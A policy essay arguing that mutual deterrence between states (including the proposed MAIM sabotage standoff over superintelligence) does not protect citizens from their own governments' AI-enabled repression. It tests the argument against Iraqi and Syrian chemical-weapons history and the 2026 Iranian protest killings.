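# Why deterrence between states does not protect citizens from their own government's use of AI

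## What does the claim that states can be deterred leave out?

Some people who work on AI safety argue that dangerous AI capabilities are safer with governments than with terrorists, because a government that attacks another country has to expect retaliation. The objection is that the threat of retaliation protects other countries but does very little for the people living under that government, which could use the same AI to watch, repress or kill them, or to make its own rule permanent.

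Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening harm that the actor expects to outweigh the gain. Large states are deterred all the time. Dan Hendrycks, who founded and directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, gave an example in the podcast interview *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025). He thinks China could take down an American power grid without great difficulty, and that it holds off partly because the United States would probably do the same in return.

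Threats work less well on non-state actors, people or groups who act without a government's authority (here mainly terrorists and criminals), than on states. They may have no territory to strike and no economy to damage, nobody may know who they are, and some of them do not mind dying. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) begins its chapter on deliberate misuse with Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult whose members released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800. The cult wanted to bring about the end of the world, so it is not obvious what threat could have deterred it.

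AI might change how many people could do something like this, or something worse. The 2023 survey by Hendrycks and colleagues cites an estimate that about 30,000 people have the talent, training and equipment to create new pathogens, and its authors expect AI assistants to raise that number by orders of magnitude. They take the chance of an engineered pandemic to rise in proportion. That is probably too simple, since most virologists have no wish to kill anyone and most people who do have that wish lack a laboratory as well as the knowledge, but the direction seems right. They also describe an experiment from 2022 in which researchers took an AI system for designing drugs and rewarded it for toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours it had produced 40,000 candidate chemical weapons. (Someone would still have to make them.)

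Hacking raises the same worry. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays by American and Chinese contributors, Kyle Chan describes how hundreds or thousands of AI agents could search a bank's or utility's systems in parallel and write code to exploit each weakness they find. Until recently, only sophisticated militaries and other large state actors could have done some of this.

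If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can refuse dangerous requests, check who its customers are and close accounts. An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers that training produces, can be downloaded, run and modified by anyone. Once the weights are released, the developer cannot cut off a user's access, users can train the safeguards away, and nobody can recall the files. Hendrycks and colleagues noted in 2023 that where many groups hold a dangerous capability, the least cautious of them may decide for everyone. Open weights also help researchers and people who would rather not depend on a handful of companies, and a rule against releasing them would take those benefits away. Somebody has to decide which capabilities justify such a rule, and who may keep them.

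### The argument of *Superintelligence Strategy*

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) separates actors whom threats can restrain from those whom threats cannot. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the AI data company Scale AI at the time. In the paper's three-part strategy, great powers deter one another from destabilising AI projects, cooperate on nonproliferation (keeping a dangerous capability from spreading to more actors), and compete in less dangerous ways, such as in drones and chip manufacturing.

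The deterrence claim concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If a state close to building it loses control of the system, every other state is in danger. If the state keeps control, it may be able to develop weapons that defeat its rivals' nuclear forces. Its rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project before it finishes, by interfering with training runs, launching a cyberattack on the datacenter or the power plant beside it, or, as a last resort, bombing. A state that expects this has less reason to try. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which each side can answer a nuclear strike with one of its own.

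MAIM's echo of nuclear deterrence is slightly misleading. As Hendrycks and Khoja explained in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM rivals act beforehand, once a project looks like an imminent threat to them. They compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The threat can work even if the target never learns who sabotaged its project.

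People disagree about whether MAIM would hold. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, points out that each major power would have to believe that some rival takes superintelligence seriously and would escalate to prevent it, and that the escalation would either succeed or end in total war. North Korea got its nuclear weapons by betting, correctly, that nobody would go far enough to stop it. Iskander Rehman and colleagues object that abandoning a programme leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to sabotage, so the threat adds little. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that escalating interference would still slow a determined state down and push it away from the riskiest methods, especially handing AI research over entirely to AI systems. This dispute hardly matters to the question about citizens, because even if MAIM worked perfectly, it would not change a government's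 power over its own people.

The case for treating states and terrorists differently can then go into four premises:

1. Major powers can credibly threaten one another, and these threats constrain what a major power intends to do, even where it has the means to do it.
2. Threats do not reliably constrain terrorists and other rogue actors.
3. AI with expert skill in virology or hacking would give rogue actors the means to cause a catastrophe.
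4. Since nobody can count on constraining what rogue actors intend, states have to limit what rogue actors are able to do.

The practical proposals follow from the fourth premise. States would track high-end AI chips and stop smugglers, roughly as they do with fissile material. Developers would guard the weights of their most capable models against theft and add safeguards that detect and refuse malicious requests.

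Hendrycks and colleagues judge that the public release of dangerous weights may be worse than a rival superpower's theft of them. This follows from their premises, because theft gives the weights to one more holder, which other states can threaten, while release gives them to everybody, including people whom nobody can threaten. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks went further and doubted that American companies should even try to make themselves secure against a superpower's spies. He argued that doing so would take many years, make the companies much less competitive, and make relations between the powers less stable.

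The same reasoning shapes the world order that the strategy aims for. Mowshowitz lists the alternatives it rejects: no restrictions at all, a moratorium that states cannot verify, and a bid by one state for a monopoly, which would invite sabotage or war. The strategy instead favors a "multipolar regime with responsible states" that excludes rogue states and terrorists.

### What the strategy has to say about citizens

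Hendrycks and colleagues warn in their 2025 paper that AI-driven surveillance might enable an "unshakable totalitarian regime", and they never claim that deterrence protects citizens from their own government.

Hendrycks and colleagues discussed the same danger at more length in the 2023 survey. They imagine governments that respond to the threat of terrorism with intense surveillance and restrict AI to a "trusted minority". They call this a likely overcorrection and think it could end in a totalitarian regime that AI then helps to keep in place. AI could collect and act on more information than earlier regimes could handle, so a small group could control a population without enlisting millions of willing functionaries. Totalitarian regimes have often fallen at a moment of weakness such as the death of a dictator, but an AI system that carried on the dictator's work would have no such moment.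 Hendrycks and colleagues consider democratic governments highly vulnerable to this kind of backsliding as well.

They proposed balancing wide access to AI against government surveillance powers. In their best case, the most dangerous AI systems either do not exist or belong to a democratically accountable body under strong checks, and nobody can use the monitoring tools against dissenters. They acknowledged that keeping powerful AI in the hands of a few might reduce terrorism but worsen the inequality of power.

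The operational part of the 2025 strategy has little of that balance. Its table of threats and responses has no row for a government's abuse of its own people, though the paper does propose giving citizens their own computing power, which bears on the problem. The omission matters because the paper also ranks possible holders of dangerous AI, and such a ranking ought to count everything each holder might do with it. If the paper only advised states on how to avoid war, its scope would be a good defence, since a paper on national security is about threats to the nation, and constitutions, courts and elections exist to deal with abuse by a government.

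The word "responsible" leaves a similar gap, because it is unclear whether it covers how a state treats its own citizens. A government could be scrupulous towards its neighbours, keep its model weights away from terrorists and answer every call on the crisis hotline, while using AI at home to find and arrest its critics. MAIM depends on the United States and China restraining each other, so a definition that is strict about civil liberties may exclude a state the regime needs. A definition that covers only conduct abroad keeps the regime together but does not indicate how a government will treat its own citizens.

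Critics of MAIM have mostly not raised the risk that governments pose to their own citizens either. The objections that Hendrycks and Khoja answer concern whether one state could pull far enough ahead to dominate, whether governments would see it coming, whether rivals could observe each other's progress, and whether anyone can define clearly enough what would trigger sabotage. All of these are about stability between states. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates the argument but still deals with what great powers would do to a rival. Citizens appear in this debate mainly as possible casualties of a foreign attack.

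### The objection as an argument of its own

Domestic repression is a government's use of surveillance, coercion or violence to stop people under its rule from opposing it. With that definition in hand, the objection also has four premises:

1. A threat of retaliation restrains an act only if somebody is both able and likely to retaliate for it.
2. When a government represses or kills people under its own rule, the victims usually lack the means to retaliate, and foreign governments usually lack a strong enough reason.
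3. AI can help a government with repression at home as well as with attacks abroad.
4. So the fact that threats hold states back from attacking each other is no evidence that governments will be restrained in using AI at home.

The weak form of the objection holds only that the argument from deterrence is incomplete, because it covers one kind of harm that states can do and leaves out another. Someone can accept this and still want to keep a model with a virologist's skills off the public internet. They would only add that a complete strategy also needs some restraint other than deterrence on the governments that hold such models.

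The strong form of the objection holds that states are no safer as recipients of AI than non-state actors. Showing that deterrence between states does not protect citizens from their own government is not enough to establish this. Defenders also have to show that the expected harm from governments using AI against their own people is at least as great as the expected harm from terrorists using it, and that courts, elections and other domestic restraints would not compensate for the lack of deterrence.

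The strong form has a further difficulty, which seems to me the most serious. Hardly anyone faces the choice that talk of "recipients" suggests, between giving a capability to states and giving it to terrorists. A government can download an open-weight model as easily as anyone else, and has far more computing power to run it on. The real choice is closer to one between limiting a capability to governments and a few companies and letting everyone have it. Defenders of the strong form must therefore show more than that governments are dangerous. They must show that letting everyone else have the capability would weaken a government's hold over its people, or at least that shutting everyone else out would tighten it. That may well be true of some capabilities, but it is hard to see how it could be true of pathogen design, since being able to make a virus does little to protect a citizen from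 the police.

The type of capability therefore matters more than either side tends to allow. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks compared chemical and biological weapons to a poor man's atom bomb, very dangerous in the hands of rogue actors but of less interest to a superpower. This is plausible for pathogens, and it supports his conclusion. But a surveillance system that reads every message a population sends is very useful to an interior ministry and of little use to a terrorist cell. Ranking AI capabilities by what terrorists could do with them would put those most useful for repression near the bottom.

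In principle, one could restrict AI's dangerous biological abilities separately from its other abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested in 2023 that developers remove biological data or biological skills from general-purpose models, which would reduce the risk from pathogens without reserving the models' other abilities for a few people. Controls on chips are less precise, because the same chip could help design a virus or help a newspaper search leaked government files, and a rule about who may own it affects both uses.

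### Who makes the objection

Hendrycks is one of the people the weak form of the objection is aimed at, yet he helped to write what is, in effect, its clearest statement. Two years before he helped to write the argument from deterrence, he, Mazeika and Woodside warned that reserving AI for a trusted minority could entrench a totalitarian regime, a danger that the argument leaves out. He has not obviously changed his mind, since the 2025 paper briefly repeats the warning, but the two works surround it with different arguments.

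The essay *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* shares one of the premises but does not draw the conclusion about deterrence. It treats limits on domestic surveillance by governments as especially important, because a government has a power over its own citizens and residents that nobody else has. Domestic mass surveillance was key to authoritarian governments in the past, and AI makes it possible to analyse personal data on a much larger scale. The essay cites recent work by Lermen and colleagues as an example, which showed that language models can identify the people behind anonymous text at scale.

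The strong form is harder to attribute to anyone in particular. The closest claims appear in the dispute over open weights. Hendrycks and colleagues, discussing the hands-off strategy, report that advocates of open release say restrictions concentrate power. Mowshowitz reports a much angrier version, in which a small minority denounces even ordinary enforcement of chip controls as a call for a global totalitarian surveillance state. He does not name anyone who says this, and he dismisses it as obvious nonsense because many other sectors already work under the same kind of rules.

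He is surely right about that version. Governments track fissile material and license laboratories, and no sensible person thinks this makes them totalitarian. But his reply addresses only whether enforcing the rules would be oppressive. Someone who holds the strong form could agree with all of this and still ask what the governments that are allowed to have the AI will do with it. The complaint about concentration of power is also not quite the same as the strong form, because a person can think that restrictions leave too much power with a few companies and governments and still believe that a terrorist with a pathogen would be worse.

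Qi Haotian, one of the Chinese contributors to the Brookings collection, questions the division between states and non-state actors on different grounds. He argues that models, data, researchers and cloud services constantly move between the two, and that private companies are often hard to place on either side. He is writing about cooperation against terrorists and criminals and does not discuss repression. His point still complicates both arguments, because companies hold much of the most capable AI. A foreign state cannot threaten a company in quite the way it threatens a government, and a government can press companies to hand over what they have.

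## Why does deterrence restrain attacks abroad but not abuse at home?

A threat of retaliation restrains a government only under certain conditions, which strategists have debated since the American economist Thomas Schelling wrote about nuclear threats during the Cold War. The government must expect others to find out who was responsible. Someone must be able and willing to retaliate, and the threat must be believable. The government must also expect to avoid punishment if it holds back. An attack on another country usually meets these conditions, but repression at home tends to fail several of them.

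Satellites can see where a missile was launched, although a cyberattack or an engineered virus is harder to trace. Victims of repression generally know who arrested them, but people elsewhere may not, because the government controls the roads, the press and the archives. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed Halabja, a Kurdish town inside Iraq. A week later a US State Department spokesman said that Iraq appeared to have used chemical weapons, but that Iran, then at war with Iraq, might have used them too. The Trench's *Allegations of Iranian Use of Chemical Weapons in the 1980–88 Gulf War* compares this statement with survivors' accounts to American doctors that planes had dropped the chemicals while families were at home.

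A country under attack has an army and perhaps allies. Citizens can strike or revolt, and soldiers may refuse to shoot them, but the government has usually prepared for that. Foreign governments have less reason to act for another country's citizens than for their own, which also makes their threats hard to believe. The United States would clearly want to respond if somebody bombed Chicago, but foreign states would clearly lose more than they could gain by going to war over a government arresting its own journalists.

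Deterrence also requires assurance, meaning that the target must expect to be spared if he complies. A robber who expects the police to shoot him whether or not he drops his gun has no reason to drop it. States can often give one another this assurance without saying anything, because a country that nobody attacks seldom has cause to start a war. Citizens find it much harder to assure their ruler. If he has tortured and killed opponents, he may well think that citizens will put him on trial, or worse, as soon as he eases the repression, and no opposition leader can promise on behalf of all the others that they won't. If he expects the same fate either way, the threat of revolt gives him no reason to stop the repression and some reason to increase it.

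### A rule for when a government holds back

These conditions fit into a simple rule. Number everyone who might retaliate from 1 to n. For each of them, let p be the chance that they retaliate and c the cost that they would impose, and let G be what the government gains from the act. The government holds back when

p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + pₙcₙ > G

All of these are the leaders' own estimates, which may be badly wrong. p is small if nobody can tell who did it or nobody cares enough to respond, and c is small if the victims are weak. Assurance that restraint will be met with restraint also affects p, because p should be the extra chance of punishment that the act brings about. If a government thinks it faces a 60 per cent chance of invasion whatever it does, the threat of invasion gives it no reason to hold back, however terrible an invasion would be.

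Every number in the following example is invented. The gain is 10 in each case.

| Act | Retaliation by foreign states | Domestic resistance | Expected cost | Does the government hold back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on another state | 0.6 × 100 = 60 | left out | 60 | Yes |
| Repression without AI | 0.05 × 40 = 2 | 0.3 × 50 = 15 | 17 | Yes |
| Repression with AI | 0.05 × 40 = 2 | 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 | 4.5 | No |

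In the example, citizens account for 15 of the 17 points of restraint at home. Repression becomes worthwhile once their chance of effective resistance falls below 0.16, roughly half its starting value, so AI would not have to cut it all the way to 0.05. If it did fall to 0.05, outsiders would have to become nearly four times as likely to retaliate to deter repression. The margin is much wider for an attack on another state, where the victim's chance of retaliating could drop from 0.6 to just above 0.1 before the attack became worthwhile.

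Different numbers could give a different answer. If outsiders cared more, or if AI helped protesters as much as the police, a government might still lose more from repression than it gained. The gain also varies. A government trying to silence a few critics might gain 10, but one facing overthrow would gain its own survival, and it is hard to think of a punishment that would outweigh that.

A ruler can weaken his own people's ability to retaliate far more easily than he can weaken a foreign army. Saddam Hussein, who ruled Iraq from 1979 to 2003, was very good at this. Kevin Woods, a retired US Army colonel who studied Iraqi records seized by American forces, described Saddam's methods at an event summarised in the Washington Institute's *Captured Documents*. According to senior Iraqi officers, Saddam picked commanders for the unit that guarded his regime on the basis of nepotism, stupidity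 and cowardice. He discouraged high-ranking officers from talking to one another and had informers in every unit. Woods thought him a genius at internal affairs but incompetent at foreign ones, largely because the methods that kept him safe at home failed when he applied them abroad.

Saddam made effective resistance less likely without AI, by relying on relatives and informers, and any government can try the same. AI matters to the objection mainly because it can make this cheaper or more thorough.

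### Iraq's chemical weapons

Saddam's Iraq is also a good test of the theory, because it had the same kind of weapon throughout and used it against some enemies but not others.

Iraq became the first country to use a nerve agent on the battlefield when it used tabun against Iranian troops in 1984. By the end of the war in 1988, it had used more than 100,000 chemical munitions on Iranians and on its own Kurdish population, according to the Iraq Survey Group, which investigated Iraq's weapons after the American-led invasion of 2003. Iran was a foreign state with a large army, and it hit back. Its aircraft attacked Iraq's main chemical weapons site in 1985, and a Scud missile attack followed in 1986. Iraq moved air defences to the site and carried on. Iran was already sending massed infantry against Iraqi lines, so it probably could not threaten much more. Saddam concluded that he could not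 defeat Iran's larger forces without chemical weapons.

Iraq used mustard gas and several nerve agents at Halabja. The attack killed about 5,000 people and left another 10,000 blind, maimed or disfigured, according to the Arms Control Association's *Report Confirms Iraq Used Sarin in 1991*. Iraqi forces gassed other Kurdish towns and villages as well. Lawfare quotes a member of the regime telling senior officials of the ruling Ba'ath party: "I will kill them all with chemical weapons! Who is going to say anything?" He apparently saw almost no chance of retaliation.

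In January 1991 an American-led coalition went to war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, which Iraq had invaded the previous August. By the time the war began, Iraq had deployed 1,000 chemical bombs and 50 nerve-agent warheads for missiles with a range of 650 kilometres. It fired missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, but none with chemical warheads, and by most accounts its troops in Kuwait did not use gas either.

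Not everybody accepts that Iraq refrained from using chemical weapons against the coalition in the Gulf War. *Iraq's Use of CW in Gulf War* (1997) cites wartime press reports that Saddam had authorised front-line commanders to use them once the coalition's ground offensive began, and a British signals officer's account of hearing the order go out. But an order permitting use is weak evidence of use. The American research organisation FAS reports that captured stockpiles in the area contained no chemical rounds, and that senior Iraqi officers all told interrogators that their divisions had never received any.

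The war ended in defeat, and on 1 March demonstrations in Basra and Najaf turned into battles between Shia fighters and Saddam's forces. Within days the revolt had spread to all the main Shia cities of the south, and by 20 March Kurdish forces had taken every city in the north, according to the Iraq Inquiry, a British public inquiry into the later war. Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who ran the weapons programmes, ordered chemical munitions for use against the Shia rebels. He asked for VX, a nerve agent, but there was none. The Iraqis settled on sarin, another nerve agent, and decided against mustard gas because it was too easy to detect.

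Helicopters then dropped sarin bombs on rebels near Karbala. One senior official put the number of bombs at 10 to 20, and another account puts it as high as 32. Most probably malfunctioned, and nobody knows how many people they killed. Kamel's men followed with up to 200 large tear gas bombs.

American ground forces stood along the ceasefire line close to the rebellion at the time, according to the US Department of Defense's *Possible Post War Use of Chemical War Agents Against Civilians by Iraq* (2000), so they were near enough to retaliate. The decision against mustard gas suggests that Iraqi officials worried about what the Americans might find out, but this worry may have changed only their choice of chemical. They also kept the attack secret fairly well. Outside investigators confirmed it only in 2004, when they could question members of the weapons programme in occupied Iraq.

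Iraq had designed the bombs it dropped on Karbala for fast jets, and they most likely malfunctioned because they fell from slow helicopters. Iraq used helicopters because the ceasefire agreed a few days earlier barred it from flying fixed-wing aircraft. *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* (Litwak 2016) distinguishes deterrence by punishment, which works on a state's intentions, from deterrence by denial, which works on its capabilities. Nobody had effectively threatened Saddam with punishment for gassing Karbala, but the ban on jets seems to have spared some of its people. The coalition had not imposed the ban for this purpose, and it let the helicopters fly because Iraq claimed to need them for carrying officials.

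### Why did Saddam hold back in January 1991?

The best-known explanation for Iraq's restraint in the 1991 Gulf War is fear of nuclear weapons. Shortly before the war, US Secretary of State James Baker warned Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, in Geneva that if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, Americans would "demand vengeance" and had the means to exact it. Most of the officers FAS describes believed Saddam had understood that the American reaction would be unacceptable to Iraq.

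Buch and Sagan (2013), in *Why Saddam never used chemical arms*, doubt that Baker's message did much to deter Saddam from using chemical weapons. Aziz refused to take Saddam the accompanying letter from President Bush, and Saddam later told interrogators he had not known that Baker's threats concerned chemical weapons. The nuclear threat was also partly a bluff. According to Bush's national security adviser, Bush had privately rejected nuclear retaliation, and the press had reported in October 1990 that the military had no plans for it.

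Saddam did take the possibility of a nuclear strike seriously. David Palkki, then deputy director of an American archive of captured Iraqi records, told the Washington Institute event that Saddam thought one might come even if Iraq used no chemical weapons. The regime rehearsed evacuating parts of Baghdad and dispersed its best troops. If Saddam expected a strike regardless, holding back his chemical weapons would have gained him little. The book chapter *Iraq versus the United States*, which also draws on captured records, gives a slightly different account, in which Iraqi leaders thought a nuclear strike unlikely as long as the war stayed limited and more likely if American losses were heavy. On that account, restraint did give them some safety, and the American arsenal influenced them even if Baker's words may not have.

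The explanation that Saddam feared for his regime has the same difficulty. Baker told Aziz that if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, the coalition's aim would change from liberating Kuwait to removing the Iraqi government. But Baker had already threatened regime change if Iraq stayed in Kuwait, and Iraq stayed. As Buch and Sagan point out, a threat cannot deter if the United States means to carry it out anyway. Saddam also burned Kuwait's oil fields, although Bush's letter had warned him not to. According to Palkki, Saddam believed that Washington had wanted to topple him since the late 1970s.

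Kamel told Saddam in January 1991 that the weapons were ready, and the missiles that reached Israel and Saudi Arabia could have carried them. This counts against the suggestion that Iraq was unable to use them. Individual commanders may have had their own reasons for holding back. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the coalition had warned them, by leaflet and loudspeaker, that they would have to answer for any chemical attack. An American officer remarked that someone who expects to be overrun soon might not want to gas the people about to capture him.

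Buch and Sagan think that Saddam was saving the weapons to keep the coalition out of Baghdad. In a recording from mid-January 1991, he tells his air force commander and his son-in-law to have the chemical and biological weapons ready for use on Riyadh, Jeddah and "all the Israeli cities", but to use them only if Iraq has no choice. He also arranged for someone else to give the order if he was no longer there. After his capture, he said that Iraq had not used the weapons because the war had not threatened its sovereignty, and that people would have called him stupid if he had. As a prisoner he had reasons to make himself sound restrained, but the recording fits his account. The Iraq Survey Group found that Saddam and many other Iraqis believed the weapons had helped to stop the coalition's advance. If they were right, deterrence between states helped to keep Saddam in power, and so left him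 free to deal with the rebels.

Golov (2013), in *Deterrence in the Gulf War*, also used captured Iraqi records and concluded that American and Israeli deterrence played only a minimal role in Saddam's restraint. Palkki concluded that deterrence succeeded, but through several factors rather than any single policy. These conclusions are closer than they sound, because Golov's finding, like Buch and Sagan's argument, counts against the idea that American and Israeli signals changed Saddam's mind. It does not imply that he would have been as careful with an enemy who could not reach Baghdad. Saving a weapon as a last resort makes sense only when the enemy can do something much worse than it has done so far.

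### What the cases have in common

Iraq gassed Iranian soldiers for years and also gassed the Kurds and the Shia inside its own borders, but it spared the coalition and Israel. Whether an enemy could do Saddam much more harm than it was already doing explains this pattern better than which side of the border it was on. The coalition and Israel could do much more, but Iran was already doing most of what it could, and the Kurds and the Shia rebels had no way to punish a chemical attack.

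The events of 1991 can also be read another way. Saddam himself said the weapons were for occasions when his hold on power was in danger. Shia rebels in Karbala endangered it more directly than coalition troops in Kuwait did, so what changed between January and March may have been how much he stood to gain, more than how weak his victims were. The rule allows for both explanations, and the events of 1991 alone can't show which mattered more. Halabja is slight evidence that weakness mattered, because its people were not about to march on Baghdad, though Iraq was still at war with Iran and Iranian soldiers were in the town. The remark to the Ba'ath officials is about what the world would do, and doesn't sound like desperation.

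A few decisions by one dictator can't settle a general question, and some of the evidence suggests that states are not easy to deter. Buch and Sagan conclude that deterrence may not work on authoritarian governments, because subordinates exaggerate the leader's strength to him and are afraid to pass on threats. Saddam incorrectly assured his advisers that his chemical arsenal was 200 times more powerful than in the war with Iran. Buch and Sagan would rather disarm such rulers where possible than rely on deterring them. The case therefore supports the objection that deterrence does not protect citizens, but it also suggests that deterrence between states is less dependable than the original argument assumes.

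### Would repression trigger MAIM?

Even if MAIM, the sabotage standoff between great powers, works as its proponents hope, rivals would sabotage only what they regard as a threat to themselves. Hendrycks and Khoja give the example of a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation of AI without human involvement.

A government could probably use existing models to read a population's messages and rank people by their likely disloyalty. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish destabilising projects from "acceptable use", so that nobody bombs a datacenter that only runs consumer services. They do not say which category domestic surveillance belongs in. It would probably count as acceptable use, but this is an inference from the purpose of the distinction, which is to avoid needless conflict between states.

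The inspections proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues would also leave abuse at home unreported. AI inspectors would examine the code in a rival's datacenter, but could report only whether it was creating new destabilising models. This limit is meant to protect commercial and military secrets, and no government would let the inspectors in without it. But it would also stop an inspector that found a datacenter full of files on dissidents from reporting them.

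MAIM also needs assurance, and this may be the more serious problem for citizens. Delaney expects China to fear that the United States would use a decisive lead in AI to force a change of regime in Beijing. Washington could promise not to, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, but he doubts that such a promise would bind anyone once the lead existed. If governments did find a way to make it binding, peace between them would depend partly on leaving one another's regimes in place, however those regimes treated their people. Such an agreement would naturally include a promise not to use sabotage in response to domestic abuse.

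Defenders of MAIM can reasonably reply that it is meant to stop bids for world domination, which is probably the worst outcome for citizens. If a single regime dominated the world, there would be no foreign state left to criticise it, shelter its exiles or outlast it. If rivals prevent a government from building superintelligence, they also prevent its interior ministry from using it. People living under a dictatorship would therefore get some protection, even though nobody would be acting for their sake.

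How much the threats protect citizens depends on whether they work and how long they last. Delaney estimates about a 25 per cent chance that they slow AI development by at least six months, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to continue for decades. Even while the standoff lasted, it would protect citizens only from what their government could do with superintelligence. A ruler who wanted only to control his own country, and could do so with the models he already had, would give his rivals no reason to interfere.

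## Can foreign governments deter a state from attacking its own people?

Foreign governments could still decide to interfere for the citizens' own sake. Strategists call a threat made to protect somebody else extended deterrence. During the Cold War, the United States protected West Germany by promising to treat a Soviet attack on it as a reason for war. It could in principle make a similar promise to Syrians or Iranians, and a ruler who believed it would have to consider the risk of American retaliation before shooting his own people. This is probably the best reply to the objection, because a stronger state would retaliate on behalf of citizens who cannot do so themselves.

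Allies are easier to protect than another government's citizens, though. American troops in West Germany would have been among the first casualties of an invasion, the German government wanted them there, and Soviet tanks crossing the border would have been unmistakable. People under a repressive government live on the attacker's side of the border, so a rescuer usually has to bomb or invade the country it means to help. The United States publicly warned Syria's government in 2012 and Iran's in January 2026, and both then did what it had warned against.

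### Syria's chemical weapons

Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria met protests with force in 2011, and a civil war followed. In 2012 US President Barack Obama called the use of chemical weapons a "red line". Assad's forces began gassing Syrians that year, according to Middlebury, an American academic institution.

In August 2013, Syrian government forces attacked Eastern Ghouta, a rebel-held suburb of Damascus, with sarin. Iran International's *Why Iran should take Trump's threat seriously* reports hundreds of deaths, while the Washington Examiner's *Trump's promise to Iranian protesters poses significant political risks* reports more than 1,000. According to *Fighting for Credibility*, a scholarly paper on America's reputation in such conflicts, Obama and his senior officials then argued at every press conference and congressional hearing that the United States had to uphold the ban on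 chemical weapons and the credibility of its warning.

Even if the president had carried out his threat to strike Syria, the punishment would probably have been fairly light. Duck of Minerva's *Syria and the Problems of Compellence* (2013), written while the strikes still looked likely, describes a plan for a few days of cruise missile attacks that would deliberately leave the balance of power on the ground unchanged. Assad was fighting for his survival, so he might well have endured the attacks and carried on. Defense Priorities, an American think tank, later argued that a strike could easily have had no effect on his calculations, though nobody can check this.

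Obama asked Congress to approve a strike on Syria, and Congress looked ready to refuse. Russia and Syria then proposed that Assad would give up his chemical weapons if Obama called off the strike. Syria joined the treaty that bans chemical weapons. Bowen, Knopf and Moran, in *The Obama Administration and Syrian Chemical Weapons*, call this a partial success because Syria gave up much of its stockpile.

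Assad kept some of his sarin after agreeing to give up his chemical weapons. A Washington Institute commentary also argued that the agreement had let him make himself indispensable, because nobody would seriously try to remove him until the last declared chemicals had left Syria, and he controlled how fast they left.

The attacks resumed, and over the course of the war Syria's government carried out dozens of them, with chlorine as well as sarin, as Quillen (2026) notes in the book review *Coercing Syria on Chemical Weapons*. No disarmament deal could have removed all the chlorine, because it has so many ordinary uses. In April 2017, after a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun, Donald Trump ordered a missile strike on a Syrian airbase. After a chemical attack on Douma a year later, the United States, Britain and France bombed sites linked to the weapons programme. The 2017 strike evidently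 did not prevent the 2018 attack. The effect of the second strike is harder to judge, because Assad's forces were by then winning and had less use for gas.

*Coercing Syria on chemical weapons* (2025), the book by Moran, Bowen and Knopf that Quillen reviewed, covers both presidencies. Scholars usually expect compellence (using threats to make somebody do something) to be harder than deterrence, because a leader who complies has visibly backed down. Knopf told Middlebury that the opposite happened in Syria, where threats had failed to stop Assad using chemical weapons but did get him to hand weapons over. In an earlier article, the three scholars wrote about the limits of a "resolve plus bombs" formula, roughly the belief that a threat works if whoever makes it is determined and well armed.

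The 2013 bargain suggests one reason why the formula falls short. The demand was limited, an American attack seemed close, and Assad could expect to stay in office if he complied. He had no such assurance before Ghouta. Obama had already called for him to go, and Assad was fighting rebels who might have killed him, so keeping his gas in storage would have done little to protect him. The threat became more effective once it came with an offer, which in practice included letting him stay in power.

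Even if the deal had worked perfectly, it would have covered only chemical weapons. Yacoubian's *Critical Junctures* describes government forces that used incendiary bombs and cluster munitions, hit hospitals and schools, and besieged opposition areas so that aid could not reach civilians. Most of the civilians Assad's government killed died by means like these, which Obama's threat did not cover. The deal probably reduced the use of chemical weapons, as Iran International's article also concludes, and that matters because sarin is a horrible way to die and other governments were watching. But a ruler can comply with such a threat by replacing gas with barrel bombs, which leaves civilians no safer.

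### What happened in Iran

The American threat to Iran applied to killing protesters by any means. On 28 December 2025 shopkeepers at Tehran's Grand Bazaar began protesting against the collapse of the currency. The protests spread and turned against the regime as a whole. On 2 January President Trump wrote that if Iran killed peaceful protesters, the United States would "come to their rescue", and that it was "locked and loaded". At least seven people had died by then, according to Michigan Public's *Trump and Iran start 2026 exchanging new threats on social media* (2026).

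This threat was more believable than Obama's. American aircraft had bombed Iran's nuclear sites the previous June. The day after Trump's post, Iran International pointed out that he had acted on threats against Iran twice, first by killing General Qassem Soleimani. Axios' *Trump threatens military force if Iran kills protesters* (2026) was more cautious, noting that the warning could deter the government, encourage the protesters, or help Tehran blame the unrest on foreign enemies.

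On 3 January Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, called the protesters "rioters" and "agents of the enemy". Iran Human Rights, a Norway-based organisation, took this as an implicit order to crack down. Its *At Least 19 Killed in First Week of Iran Nationwide Protests* (2026) reports 19 protesters dead after the first week, and its *Internet Blackout Amid Growing Iran Protests* (2026) reports at least 51 dead after thirteen days. The organisation was still verifying reports of dozens more deaths.

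The protests of 8 January were larger than those of the days before. That evening the government cut off the internet and mobile networks across Iran. In interviews for the Center for Human Rights in Iran's *Unreported Atrocities* (2026), witnesses in smaller cities described shoot-to-kill orders issued between 8 and 9 p.m. They also described snipers, heavy machine guns and people shot while trying to retrieve bodies. A hospital in Tehran reported more than 700 patients with eye injuries in three days, many from shotgun pellets.

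Most of the killing was over within two days. Iran Human Rights later established the date of death for most of the victims it had identified. *Iran protest death toll exposed* (Vilches Arguello, 2026) reports that 91 per cent of those deaths, 3,356 in all, fell on 8 and 9 January.

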